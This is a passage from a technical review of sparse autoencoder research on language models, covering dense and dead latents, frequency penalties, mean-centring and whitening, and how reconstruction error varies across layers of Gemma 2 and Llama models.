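Here enc and dec are a latent's encoder and decoder directions. When two latents have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, both cosines are near −1, so their product is near 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score near 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for duplicates and found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appeared at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, and in the TopK SAEs at layer 25 of that model and layer 11 of GPT-2 small.

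Pairs make sense because a latent's value can't be negative. Suppose the activations contain a signal that varies along a line, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the sparsity penalty makes a latent worth activating only when its value exceeds 0.5. One latent can cover the positive side and another the negative side. Each fires on 31% of tokens, and neither fires on the 38% in the middle. A single latent could cover nearly the whole line only if the SAE's offset moved the starting point far into one tail, and it would then fire on more than 90% of tokens. The pair uses an extra latent but lowers the L0.

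This also explains the usual range of densities. If the two latents never fire together, their densities can't add up to more than 100%, so in a balanced pair neither can exceed 50%. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract with nearly the same title as the paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that paired latents never fire on the same token.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

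Opposite pairs are still compatible with the artefact view, because training might build them out of directions that mean nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether dense latents would return after they had removed the part of the activations that those latents reconstruct:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and find its dense latents.
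2. Take the subspace that those latents span, and set every activation's component in it to zero.
3. Train a new SAE on the altered activations.
4. For comparison, repeat the second and third steps with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

They did this with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, training on a billion tokens of web text and measuring densities on 100 million tokens from another collection. At both widths, almost no dense latents formed when the dense subspace was missing, but they did form when the subspace of sparse latents was missing. The number of dense latents in each run settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, which counts against the idea that longer training would remove them.

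Dense latents at this layer therefore depend on specific directions in the activations. An SAE trained without those directions did not learn any along other directions, as it might have if the loss alone produced dense latents.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because dense latents fire so often that their subspace probably carries much more variance than that of an equal number of sparse latents. Removing it may prevent dense latents from forming only because no direction with large, constant variation is left, whether or not the language model uses that variation. A stricter control would remove a subspace that the dense latents do not span but that carries the same variance.

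The loss could still play a part. The activations may supply a signal that varies on every token, while the L0 penalty for representing that signal with a dense pair is small. An autoencoder trained with a different loss might represent it differently.

Even if the dense subspace is real, each dense latent may not correspond to something real. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Suppose two independent signals both follow the normal distribution in the earlier example. An SAE could use one pair of latents for each signal, or two pairs that each mix both signals equally. Both arrangements give the same reconstruction quality and the same densities, so training doesn't favor the unmixed one. This is less of a problem for sparse features, because they rarely occur together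 and mixing them would make latents fire more often. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suspect that some of their latents mix position in the sentence with position in the paragraph.

### What dense latents represent

To show that the language model has a use for these directions, Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six kinds with automatic tests. One kind is a pair of latents that reconstructs most of PC1. The other five are:

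| Kind | What it follows | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph: mostly before layer 10. Text: all depths |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This category predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
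| Context-binding | Which of two subjects in the text is current | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight in the ten weakest output directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first character | Dense only at the last layer |

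AUC measures how well one variable predicts another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The position latents are among the easier dense latents to accept as real signals. Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and compared each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. When they inserted extra line breaks in the middle of a paragraph, a paragraph latent at layer 5 did not respond to them, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than formatting. A model needs positional information everywhere, for example to judge when a sentence is likely to end.

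The evidence for nullspace latents comes from an intervention. At its last step, a language model rescales the residual vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Some directions hardly change any score but add to the vector's size. If the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in such a direction has length 4, the whole vector has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves the first part with length 0.6, compared with 1.0 if the second part were absent. A large component in these directions therefore shrinks all the differences between scores and makes the prediction less certain.

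When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents at layer 25, the model's predictions became more certain, as expected from this mechanism. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect, so the mechanism explains only some of the group.

Context-binding latents are harder to assess. They fire on long runs of tokens, and the subject they seem to follow changes from text to text. In one article a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether this was coincidence, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where the first latent fired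 or those where the second did.

For the 11 pairs with the best results, all in layers 12 to 17, the judge found only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, but 53% to 80% unclear when it used passages from other texts. The directions may work as a slot that holds whatever subject is current, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they stand for some abstract property that is hard to put into words.

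Together, the identified kinds cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features with no underlying dense signal, so these could still be training artefacts.

### How the number changes with depth

Sun and colleagues plot the share of dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using four density thresholds from 5% to 30%:

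| Layers | Number of dense latents | Dense subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Brief spikes just above the 5% and 10% thresholds, none at 20% or 30% | Similar across these layers |
| 5 to 23 | Nearly constant at every threshold | Similar across layers 10 to 22, but different from the early one |
| 24 and 25 | A rise, to about 105 at layer 25 | Different from all earlier layers |

Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 are dense. These 21 make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so there are about 105 in total. That is only 0.6% of the dictionary, but each dense latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the L0.

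Sun and colleagues attribute the early spikes to variation between training runs. The spikes consist mostly of meaningful-word latents, and a small change in density, such as from 9% to 11%, is enough to add a latent to the count. The rise in the last layers is better supported because it coincides with new kinds of latent and a new subspace. It also fits the role of those layers, which turn the model's activations into a prediction. But Gemma Scope did not fix L0, and an SAE with a higher L0 has more room for dense latents, so the choice of SAE at each layer could explain part of any difference between layers.

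The retraining test used layer 25, which is unlike most of the network. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents there and alphabet latents another 20%, and alphabet latents are not dense at any earlier layer. For the stable stretch from layer 5 to layer 23, the evidence that dense latents are real signals comes from the opposite pairs and the steering and correlation tests. Nobody has shown by retraining that dense latents in those layers depend on their subspace in the same way.

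### Penalising frequency directly

Smith and colleagues tried the opposite approach and changed the loss so that dense latents would not form. They added a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

```
L0 penalty:                    λ Σ p_i
quadratic-frequency penalty:   λ Σ (p_i + p_i² / p₀)
```

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. A latent that fires much less often than this receives almost the ordinary L0 penalty. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 1% higher than the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and five times as large for one that fires on 40%. Smith and colleagues considered using the squared term alone, but that would penalise very rare latents too little and cluster all the frequencies around their average.

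They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with ordinary JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty, but it still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. They plot this drop in reconstruction quality but don't give a number for it.

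The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores across latents. Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict where it would fire. The scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. They preferred to weight each latent by how often it fires, because a few uninterpretable latents that are active on most tokens barely affect an equal average. An SAE could score well on an equal average by using almost all of its latents for pairs of adjacent words and relying on a few dense ones for the real reconstruction.

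On weighted scores, the new SAEs tended to beat ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the new SAEs' scores rose as L0 increased, while those of other types fell. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

McDougall and colleagues adapted the idea for Gemma Scope 2. To their main penalty, which steers L0 towards a target L*, they added a second one for dense latents:

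```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)² + penalty on high-frequency latents
```

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. Like the ordinary L0 penalty, the middle term doesn't specifically discourage dense latents, so the last term is needed for that. McDougall and colleagues describe the last term as a penalty based on each latent's frequency within a batch, but give no formula. An aggressive version removed every latent with an activation frequency above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They don't report how this affected reconstruction.

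The penalty makes dense latents a poor basis for comparing Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. If a Gemma Scope 2 SAE has no dense latents, that may reflect the strength of the penalty more than the layer or the model.

### Does a penalty remove the signal or spread it?

An SAE can lower the new penalty without giving up any of the signal. Take a latent that fires on 40% of tokens, and replace it with several latents that share its decoder direction but fire on different kinds of text. The reconstruction stays the same. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalties are:

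| Arrangement | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent on 40% of tokens | 0.40λ | 2.00λ |
| Four latents on 10% each | 0.40λ | 0.80λ |
| Forty latents on 1% each | 0.40λ | 0.44λ |

The L0 penalty is the same in every row, but the new penalty falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last. Training can produce such a split only if the encoder can distinguish the kinds of text. The additional latents are then unavailable for other features, though this may matter little with 131,072 latents.

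Training could also raise the latent's threshold so that it fires only on tokens where the signal is strong. At a density of 40%, the penalty for each further activation is 9λ instead of λ, so a value has to be three times as large to be worth keeping. Losing the weaker part of the signal would increase reconstruction error.

Error rose only slightly at layer 20, which suggests that spreading is the larger effect. If the dense latents there carried a substantial share of the variance, as dense latents probably do, losing most of that share should have raised the error more. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility and warned that the penalty might turn each dense latent into several that are just as hard to interpret. They added that Gated SAEs might do the same, in which case their lower count of dense latents would be weak evidence of how well they represent the model.

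A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the update's section on the penalty, similarly objected that dense latents might be the axes of a space the model really uses, and that breaking them up could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The reply said this was "pretty plausible" and that the team had published the method as an idea for others to try, not as a proven improvement.

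Researchers could separate the two effects with a fairly simple experiment. They would train one SAE with the penalty and one without it on the same layer, take the dense subspace from the one without it, and compare how well both reconstruct the activations inside that subspace. Similar errors would mean that the penalty had spread the signal over more latents, while a much higher error with the penalty would mean that it had removed the signal. Neither Smith and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report this comparison.

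Even if the signal is only spread across more latents, the harm may depend on the layer. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside a dense latent for one letter, there are latents for two-letter beginnings such as "br" that fire on only 0.6% of tokens. Splitting a dense alphabet latent further in this way could produce latents that still make sense. Distance from the start of a text has no such natural parts, so splitting a position latent by topic would give many latents that each encode the same distance in a different kind of document.

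## Why latents die in some layers and models, 2026

A constant offset in a model's activations can leave an SAE with some latents that fire on every token and others that never fire. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) argue that such offsets explain much of the difference in dead latents between models and layers. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on language, image, protein and genome models. Almost no latents were dead in the SAEs trained on GPT-2, compared with 72% for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, over 80% of latents were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

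Simon and colleagues found that most latents in the affected layers were dead before training began. They had first suspected that the offset disrupted the gradients during training.

### A constant part and a varying part

In their SAEs, the encoder first subtracts a learned bias b from the activation, and the decoder adds it back at the end. All biases start at zero. Write w for the encoder direction of one latent and μ for the mean activation over all tokens. Before ReLU and TopK, the latent's value on activation x is:

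```
w·x  =  w·μ  +  w·(x − μ)
        shift   signal
```

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal varies with the token. Suppose one entry of the activation is always close to 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If w has length 1 and its weight on the large entry is 0.01, the shift is +10 and the latent fires on almost every token. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10, and the latent needs a signal ten standard deviations above average to fire.

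Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset with a ratio:

```
γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖
```

σ contains the standard deviation of each entry of the activation. A high γ means the constant part is large relative to the variation between tokens. If the variation is the same, one entry with a mean of 1,000 gives the same γ as ten entries with a mean of 316 each.

They train on the original activations but rescale each token's activation to a common size before measuring γ. Rescaling a token multiplies all its latents' initial values by the same number, so it doesn't change which of them are largest. Without rescaling, a few tokens with large activations inflate σ and hide the offset. In GPT-2, the rescaled γ is typically 2.5 times the raw one. In DINOv3-7B, an image model, raw γ ranks the layers in the wrong order, as layers with higher raw γ have fewer dead latents.

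### Two ways to be dead at the start

A latent can be dead because its value is negative on every token, which Simon and colleagues call dead by ReLU. They estimate the share of such latents as follows, for activations with n entries and a sample of N tokens:

1. Each encoder direction starts as a random vector of length 1. Its product with a fixed vector of length L is approximately normal, with standard deviation L/√n, so the shifts of different latents have standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n.
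2. By the same argument, one latent's signal typically has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√n across tokens.
3. The largest signal among N tokens is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The latent is dead if its shift is so negative that even this signal can't bring the total above zero, meaning a shift below −C‖σ‖/√n.

Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C/γ, so:

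```
share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C / γ)
```

The dimension n cancels out, which allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

A latent with a positive value can still be dead by TopK if it is never among the k largest on any token. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents come out on top every time. To fire, a latent must then reach the shift that only k of the M latents exceed. In units of the shifts' standard deviation, this bar is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/M), and the same steps give:

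```
share dead by TopK = Φ(t_k − C / γ)
```

Latents with negative values can't reach this bar either, so the second share includes the first.

For N = 100,000, C is 4.26, so C/γ is 0.85 at γ = 5. For k = 64 and a width of 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The share of latents that are dead is then Φ(−0.85), or 20%, under ReLU and Φ(1.57), or 94%, under TopK.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Latents left, of 8,192 |
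|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The ReLU share can't exceed half, because random directions are as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. The TopK formula uses the same threshold for every token, which is a good approximation only above about γ = 3.

The formula also implies that increasing the width helps little when γ is high. At γ = 5 and k = 64, quadrupling the width to 32,768 raises the number of latents alive at the start from about 480 to only about 690.

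Neither formula contains the sparsity coefficient λ, so an offset could explain why Cunningham and colleagues found dead latents on Pythia's MLP neurons even at λ = 0. Simon and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream, so they did not test this.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set γ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with γ, and the ReLU formula closely matched the counts. The results were the same whether they changed γ through the mean or through the variation, which supports using the ratio of the two.

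They then counted dead latents at initialisation on real activations from 454 layers across 19 models. Ranking the layers by γ gave a similar order to ranking them by number of dead latents, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders) of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

The formulas predict the dead share less accurately when the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 samples was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution. Some latents that the formula classified as dead therefore fired on rare inputs. In the protein models where this was most visible, the ReLU formula overestimated the dead share by 5 to 15% for γ between about 5 and 15.

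Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models, and 48 of those are from two versions of ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. The correlations are therefore mostly evidence about image, protein and genome models. They also describe the SAE before training, and many latents that start dead recover later.

### What the test says about language models

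Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on three language models in their suite, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, using one middle layer of each. For every one of these models, they found settings that left no dead latents. They don't tabulate γ by layer, and the suite has no Llama, Gemma or Qwen models.

They do give one layer per model at initialisation, the one with the most dead latents after removal of the mean:

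| Model | Layer | Dead at the start | Dead at the start with the mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 18 | 10.3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 32.7% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | 5 | 67.5% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 25 | 51.3% | 0% |

Removing the mean eliminated all of these deaths, so the offset caused them. Other layers may have had more dead latents before this step. Still, a third of the latents in GPT-2's last layer were dead at the start of training, even though training at layer 6 could end with no dead latents. Counting dead latents only in a middle layer can therefore miss a problem elsewhere in the same model, although these figures don't show how many of the last layer's dead latents would have recovered.

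### How dead latents recover

A dead latent's encoder weights receive no gradient from the main loss, so the latent can recover only if something else in the SAE changes. Simon and colleagues tracked dead latents on synthetic activations and found that the two kinds recover in different ways.

Latents that are dead because TopK never selects them recover when the live latents' values fall. At first, the latents that point towards the mean fire on every token and learn to reconstruct the mean. Once they have, their values decrease, so a latent needs a lower value to enter the top k. At γ = 20, most latents that were dead for this reason recovered within about 200,000 training steps, even when Simon and colleagues held the bias b fixed.

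Latents that are dead by ReLU depend on the bias. As b approaches μ, the encoder subtracts the offset and the shift disappears. When the bias was held fixed, these latents stayed dead for the whole run. When it could learn, they recovered, but slowly:

| γ | Share of the mean learned by the bias |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% within 200,000 steps |
| About 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
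| 30 or more | 50 to 70% after 2 million steps |

At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples.

The bias learns slowly because it is added to the weighted input, so it has to change by the full size of the offset. An encoder weight multiplies its input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large. If each step moved a bias entry by at most 0.0001, 100,000 steps could move it by at most 10, far short of an offset of 1,000.

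The second reason the bias learns the mean slowly is that live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias towards it. Simon and colleagues tested this at γ = 20 by freezing every latent and training only the bias. The bias learned about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps, compared with about 87% after a million steps of normal training.

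Recovery time therefore depends on the length of μ as well as on γ. AlphaFold 3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead latents, but the mean activation was 160 times longer in AlphaFold 3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold 3 still had 98% dead latents, while ESM3 had 83%. Dividing all activations at a site by one number, as Gemma Scope does, leaves γ unchanged but can shorten a long mean, which by this account should help the bias catch up.

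### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

The falling bar also creates new dead latents. As the live latents' values decrease, some drop below zero on every token and become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recoveries from death by TopK. At γ = 30 or more, they cancelled nearly all, so the total number of dead latents barely changed even though many latents switched between live and dead.

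AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead latents, reduces these new deaths by giving a gradient to latents that have positive values but are not in the top k. This helps them stay above zero while the top-k threshold falls. Because AuxK applies ReLU first, it gives no gradient to latents whose values are already negative. It also didn't noticeably speed up the learning of the bias.

On synthetic data, AuxK could therefore determine whether latents fully recovered or stayed dead when γ was about 10 to 20. At 30 or more, most latents dead by ReLU had been that way from the start, and AuxK did little to revive them. These ranges don't transfer exactly to real models. At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is only about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, and AuxK lowered this only to about 25%.

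Gamma also makes it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in their largest SAE on GPT-4. They used AuxK and matched encoder and decoder directions, but Simon and colleagues point out that they also removed the mean. Gao and colleagues said only that this helped training and did not test its effect separately, so it may be part of the reason so few latents died.

### Starting the bias at the mean

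Mean-centring sets b to μ before training instead of learning it during training. This has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every activation, so the shift is zero for every latent. It adds no computation when the SAE runs.

Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3. At layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout training. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia because they had few dead latents at the layers tested.

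The additional live latents were useful on ESM3, where Simon and colleagues tested whether single latents could identify 187 known biological concepts. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents identified 100 of the concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents identified 73. The researchers didn't run a comparable test on a language model.

The mean activation can be a poor centre. In four models, including both versions of ModernBERT, a few tokens with extreme activations pulled the mean far from the typical token. Subtracting it at layer 16 of ModernBERT raised the share of latents dead at the start from 55% to 89%. Simon and colleagues instead used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, which a few extreme tokens barely affect, and no latents at that layer were dead at the start. Using the geometric median could also matter for other language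 models with massive activations at single tokens.

Centring also helped SAEs that use ReLU or JumpReLU, but they did not always stay sparse. On AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640 instead of the intended 64.

### Activations with few strong directions

Evo 1 was also the only exception among the middle layers tested with TopK. Centring lowered its share of dead latents at the start of training from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead at the end. In this layer, 4 of the 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance. Latents that point partly along those components have large signals and fill the top k on every input, so the other latents' signals are too small to be selected.

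To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues equalised the variances of the components step by step. The share of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero a little over halfway through. They describe layers by their effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. Centring alone left a substantial share of dead latents in layers whose effective rank was below about 2% of the activation dimension. The layers in the table of language models above had effective ranks between 20% and 46% of that dimension, so they needed only centring.

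A milder form of the same problem occurs in attention outputs. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They attribute this largely to the linear map that mixes the attention heads. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs are trained on activations from before that map, so they may be less affected.

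The percentages in the two papers aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from standard deviations and Simon and colleagues from variances. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first method gives an effective rank of 1.36 and the second gives 1.06. The 2% limit therefore doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues' figures.

The attention output usually has a lower effective rank than the residual stream, but there are exceptions. At the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the residual stream.

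### Dead latents by layer in Llama 3.1 8B

Wang and colleagues also counted dead latents in the Llama Scope SAEs, which had been released without counts by layer. The attention SAEs at every layer and the MLP SAEs at the last two layers had the most, and they were trained on the activations with the lowest effective rank. Llama Scope had concluded that dead latents were rarely an issue overall, which didn't reflect this clear difference between sites.

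They then trained new TopK SAEs at three layers with a fixed k. With 32,768 latents, the dead shares were:

| Layer and site | Effective rank, of 4,096 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 7, residual | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, residual | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
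| 23, residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Effective rank clearly separates the two sites, but it doesn't explain the differences within the residual stream. The three residual layers have almost the same effective rank, yet at k = 32 the share of dead latents is 0.3% at layer 23 and 45.7% at layer 15. An offset in the mean could explain this gap, since Wang and colleagues started all biases at zero and their encoder did not subtract the mean. Measuring γ at these layers would be a simple way to test this, but neither paper reports it.

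So the same k can work well at one layer and badly at another. At layer 15, raising k from 32 to 64 reduced the share of dead latents from 45.7% to 8.0%. The effect of width also varies by layer. With k = 32, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents roughly quadrupled the number of live latents at layer 23, but only about doubled it at layer 15, from roughly 12,000 to 25,300.

### Starting latents in the active subspace

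The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, active subspace initialisation, changes only the SAE's starting weights:

1. Find the principal components of a sample of activations and keep the strongest ones, by default 768 of 4,096.
2. Start with random decoder directions and remove any part that lies outside those components.
3. Point each encoder direction the same way as its decoder direction.

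They compared it with ordinary TopK training and with AuxK on the attention output at layer 15, with 32,768 latents and k = 50:

| Training | Dead latents | Normalised error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| With AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| With subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

AuxK had already prevented most of the deaths here, so the remaining gain was modest. At layer 7, subspace initialisation gave lower error than AuxK, even though it left about 5,300 latents dead and AuxK left only 98. Some of the latents that AuxK keeps alive evidently add little to the reconstruction, so a lower dead count doesn't always mean a better SAE.

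With about a million latents, ordinary training left 87% dead. Subspace initialisation alone left more dead latents than AuxK did, and getting below 1% also required replacing the usual optimiser, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. For a latent that rarely fires, these averages go stale and can cause too large an update when it does fire. SparseAdam updates its averages only when the latent is active.

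The method made little difference on the residual stream at layer 15, and it failed with Llama Scope's schedule, in which k starts high and then falls. Wang and colleagues found in similar JumpReLU runs that latents drifted out of the chosen subspace while L0 was high. The method also didn't help in the very low-rank layers that Simon and colleagues tested, because one component still dominated the others inside the subspace. On Evo 1, it substantially lowered the share of dead latents only when they kept one or two components, which made nearly all latents start out alike.

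In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause of dead latents, but in their discussion they claim only a strong correlation and leave the causal mechanism open. The experiment on Evo 1 is good evidence that unequal variances can cause latents to die, but the layer tested is an extreme case. The experiment doesn't show how many of the dead latents in Llama's attention SAEs have the same cause.

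### Whitening and its cost

For very low-rank layers, Simon and colleagues recommend whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so all directions have the same variance. With whitening, no latents were dead at the start in any of the layers they list, including Evo 1's. But if the training error is computed on whitened activations, a direction counts as much as one that originally had a thousand times its variance.

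Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, measured the effects of whitening at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They restored the original scale before computing the reconstruction error, so their loss did not weight every direction equally. Explained variance still fell, from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs and from 0.81 to 0.77 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In both types, single latents became about five percentage points more accurate at identifying labelled concepts.

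Whitening also improved the separation of concepts into different latents for L1 SAEs, but had no significant effect for TopK SAEs. The five measures don't include dead latents, so the gains can't be attributed to having more live latents. For a language-model layer where centring already prevents most deaths, losing four percentage points of explained variance to whitening is a substantial drawback unless the researcher mainly wants latents that are easier to interpret.

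### Deaths that begin during training

Latents that are alive at the start of training can still die if the sparsity penalty or learning rate is too high. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on an image-generation model. The activations' geometry caused no dead latents at the start, but about 80% died during training with the strongest L1 penalty they tried. On synthetic data, too high a learning rate could kill over 90% of latents. Gamma doesn't predict deaths from either cause.

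Ghost gradients, the older training signal for dead latents, helped with some deaths that began during training but not with those caused by an offset. Simon and colleagues suspect the signal becomes too weak when a latent's value is far below zero. This might partly explain why ghost gradients did little on Anthropic's larger models, but testing it would require knowing γ for the layers Anthropic used.

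## Reconstruction error and the gain from width at each depth, 2026

Even when nearly all of their latents are alive, SAEs can reconstruct one layer much less accurately than another. Gao and colleagues found that part of the error on GPT-4 would remain however wide the SAE became, but they fitted their scaling law at a single depth. Later studies examined what the error consists of and how quickly it falls with width at each layer.

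### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's error a linear formula could predict from the activation itself. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. Their procedure was:

1. Compute the error e = x − x̂ on about 150,000 activations.
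2. Use linear regression to find the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e.
3. On 97,000 other activations, treat Bx as the linear error and the rest, e − Bx, as the nonlinear error.

The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It explained less in SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0.

Missing features would produce linear error. If an SAE has no latent for a feature with direction d, the whole feature ends up in the error, and a matrix that picks out the component along d can roughly recover it. When the SAE has a latent for the feature but gives it slightly wrong values, the error depends on which latents fire, and no fixed matrix can reproduce that. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error is mostly features the SAE hasn't learned, along with some dense structure, and that the nonlinear error is mostly mistakes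 the SAE introduces.

To check this, they trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The FVU was 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part, and latents from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. They found clearer support when they added known amounts of noise to an SAE's output, and the estimated nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the added noise.

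The effect of SAE width on nonlinear error varied with depth. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, so all the improvement came from the linear part. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, it fell somewhat with width. This difference is uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those four layers, but it suggests that extra width may help least in the middle of the network.

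Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a better one, a greedy search that chose the active latents for each activation. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Each part of the error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

### The error profile over 68 layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) was the first study of SAE scaling across layers. It evaluated 844 residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope, 312 on the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 on the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

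In both models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, dips in the later middle layers and rises sharply at the end. A higher L0 lowers the error at every depth but doesn't change the shape of this profile. The profile was also nearly the same on web text and Wikipedia articles. A single sparsity setting therefore can't give equal error at every layer of these models.

The profile describes ordinary tokens and excludes some of the most unusual ones. For each token, Zaher and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared length of the activation. They then dropped the 5% of tokens with the highest values and the 5% with the lowest, and averaged the rest. Without this trimming, a few tokens pulled the average far from the median.

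Like the explained variance in Llama Scope, this measure doesn't subtract the mean activation. Some of the rises and dips could therefore come from layer-to-layer changes in the offset or in the share of variance along PC1. Zaher and colleagues found the same shape with cosine distance, which ignores activation length, but a shared offset lowers cosine distance too.

### The width exponent

For a fixed L0, the scaling law gives the error L of an SAE with M latents as:

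```
L = A · M^(−α) + B
```

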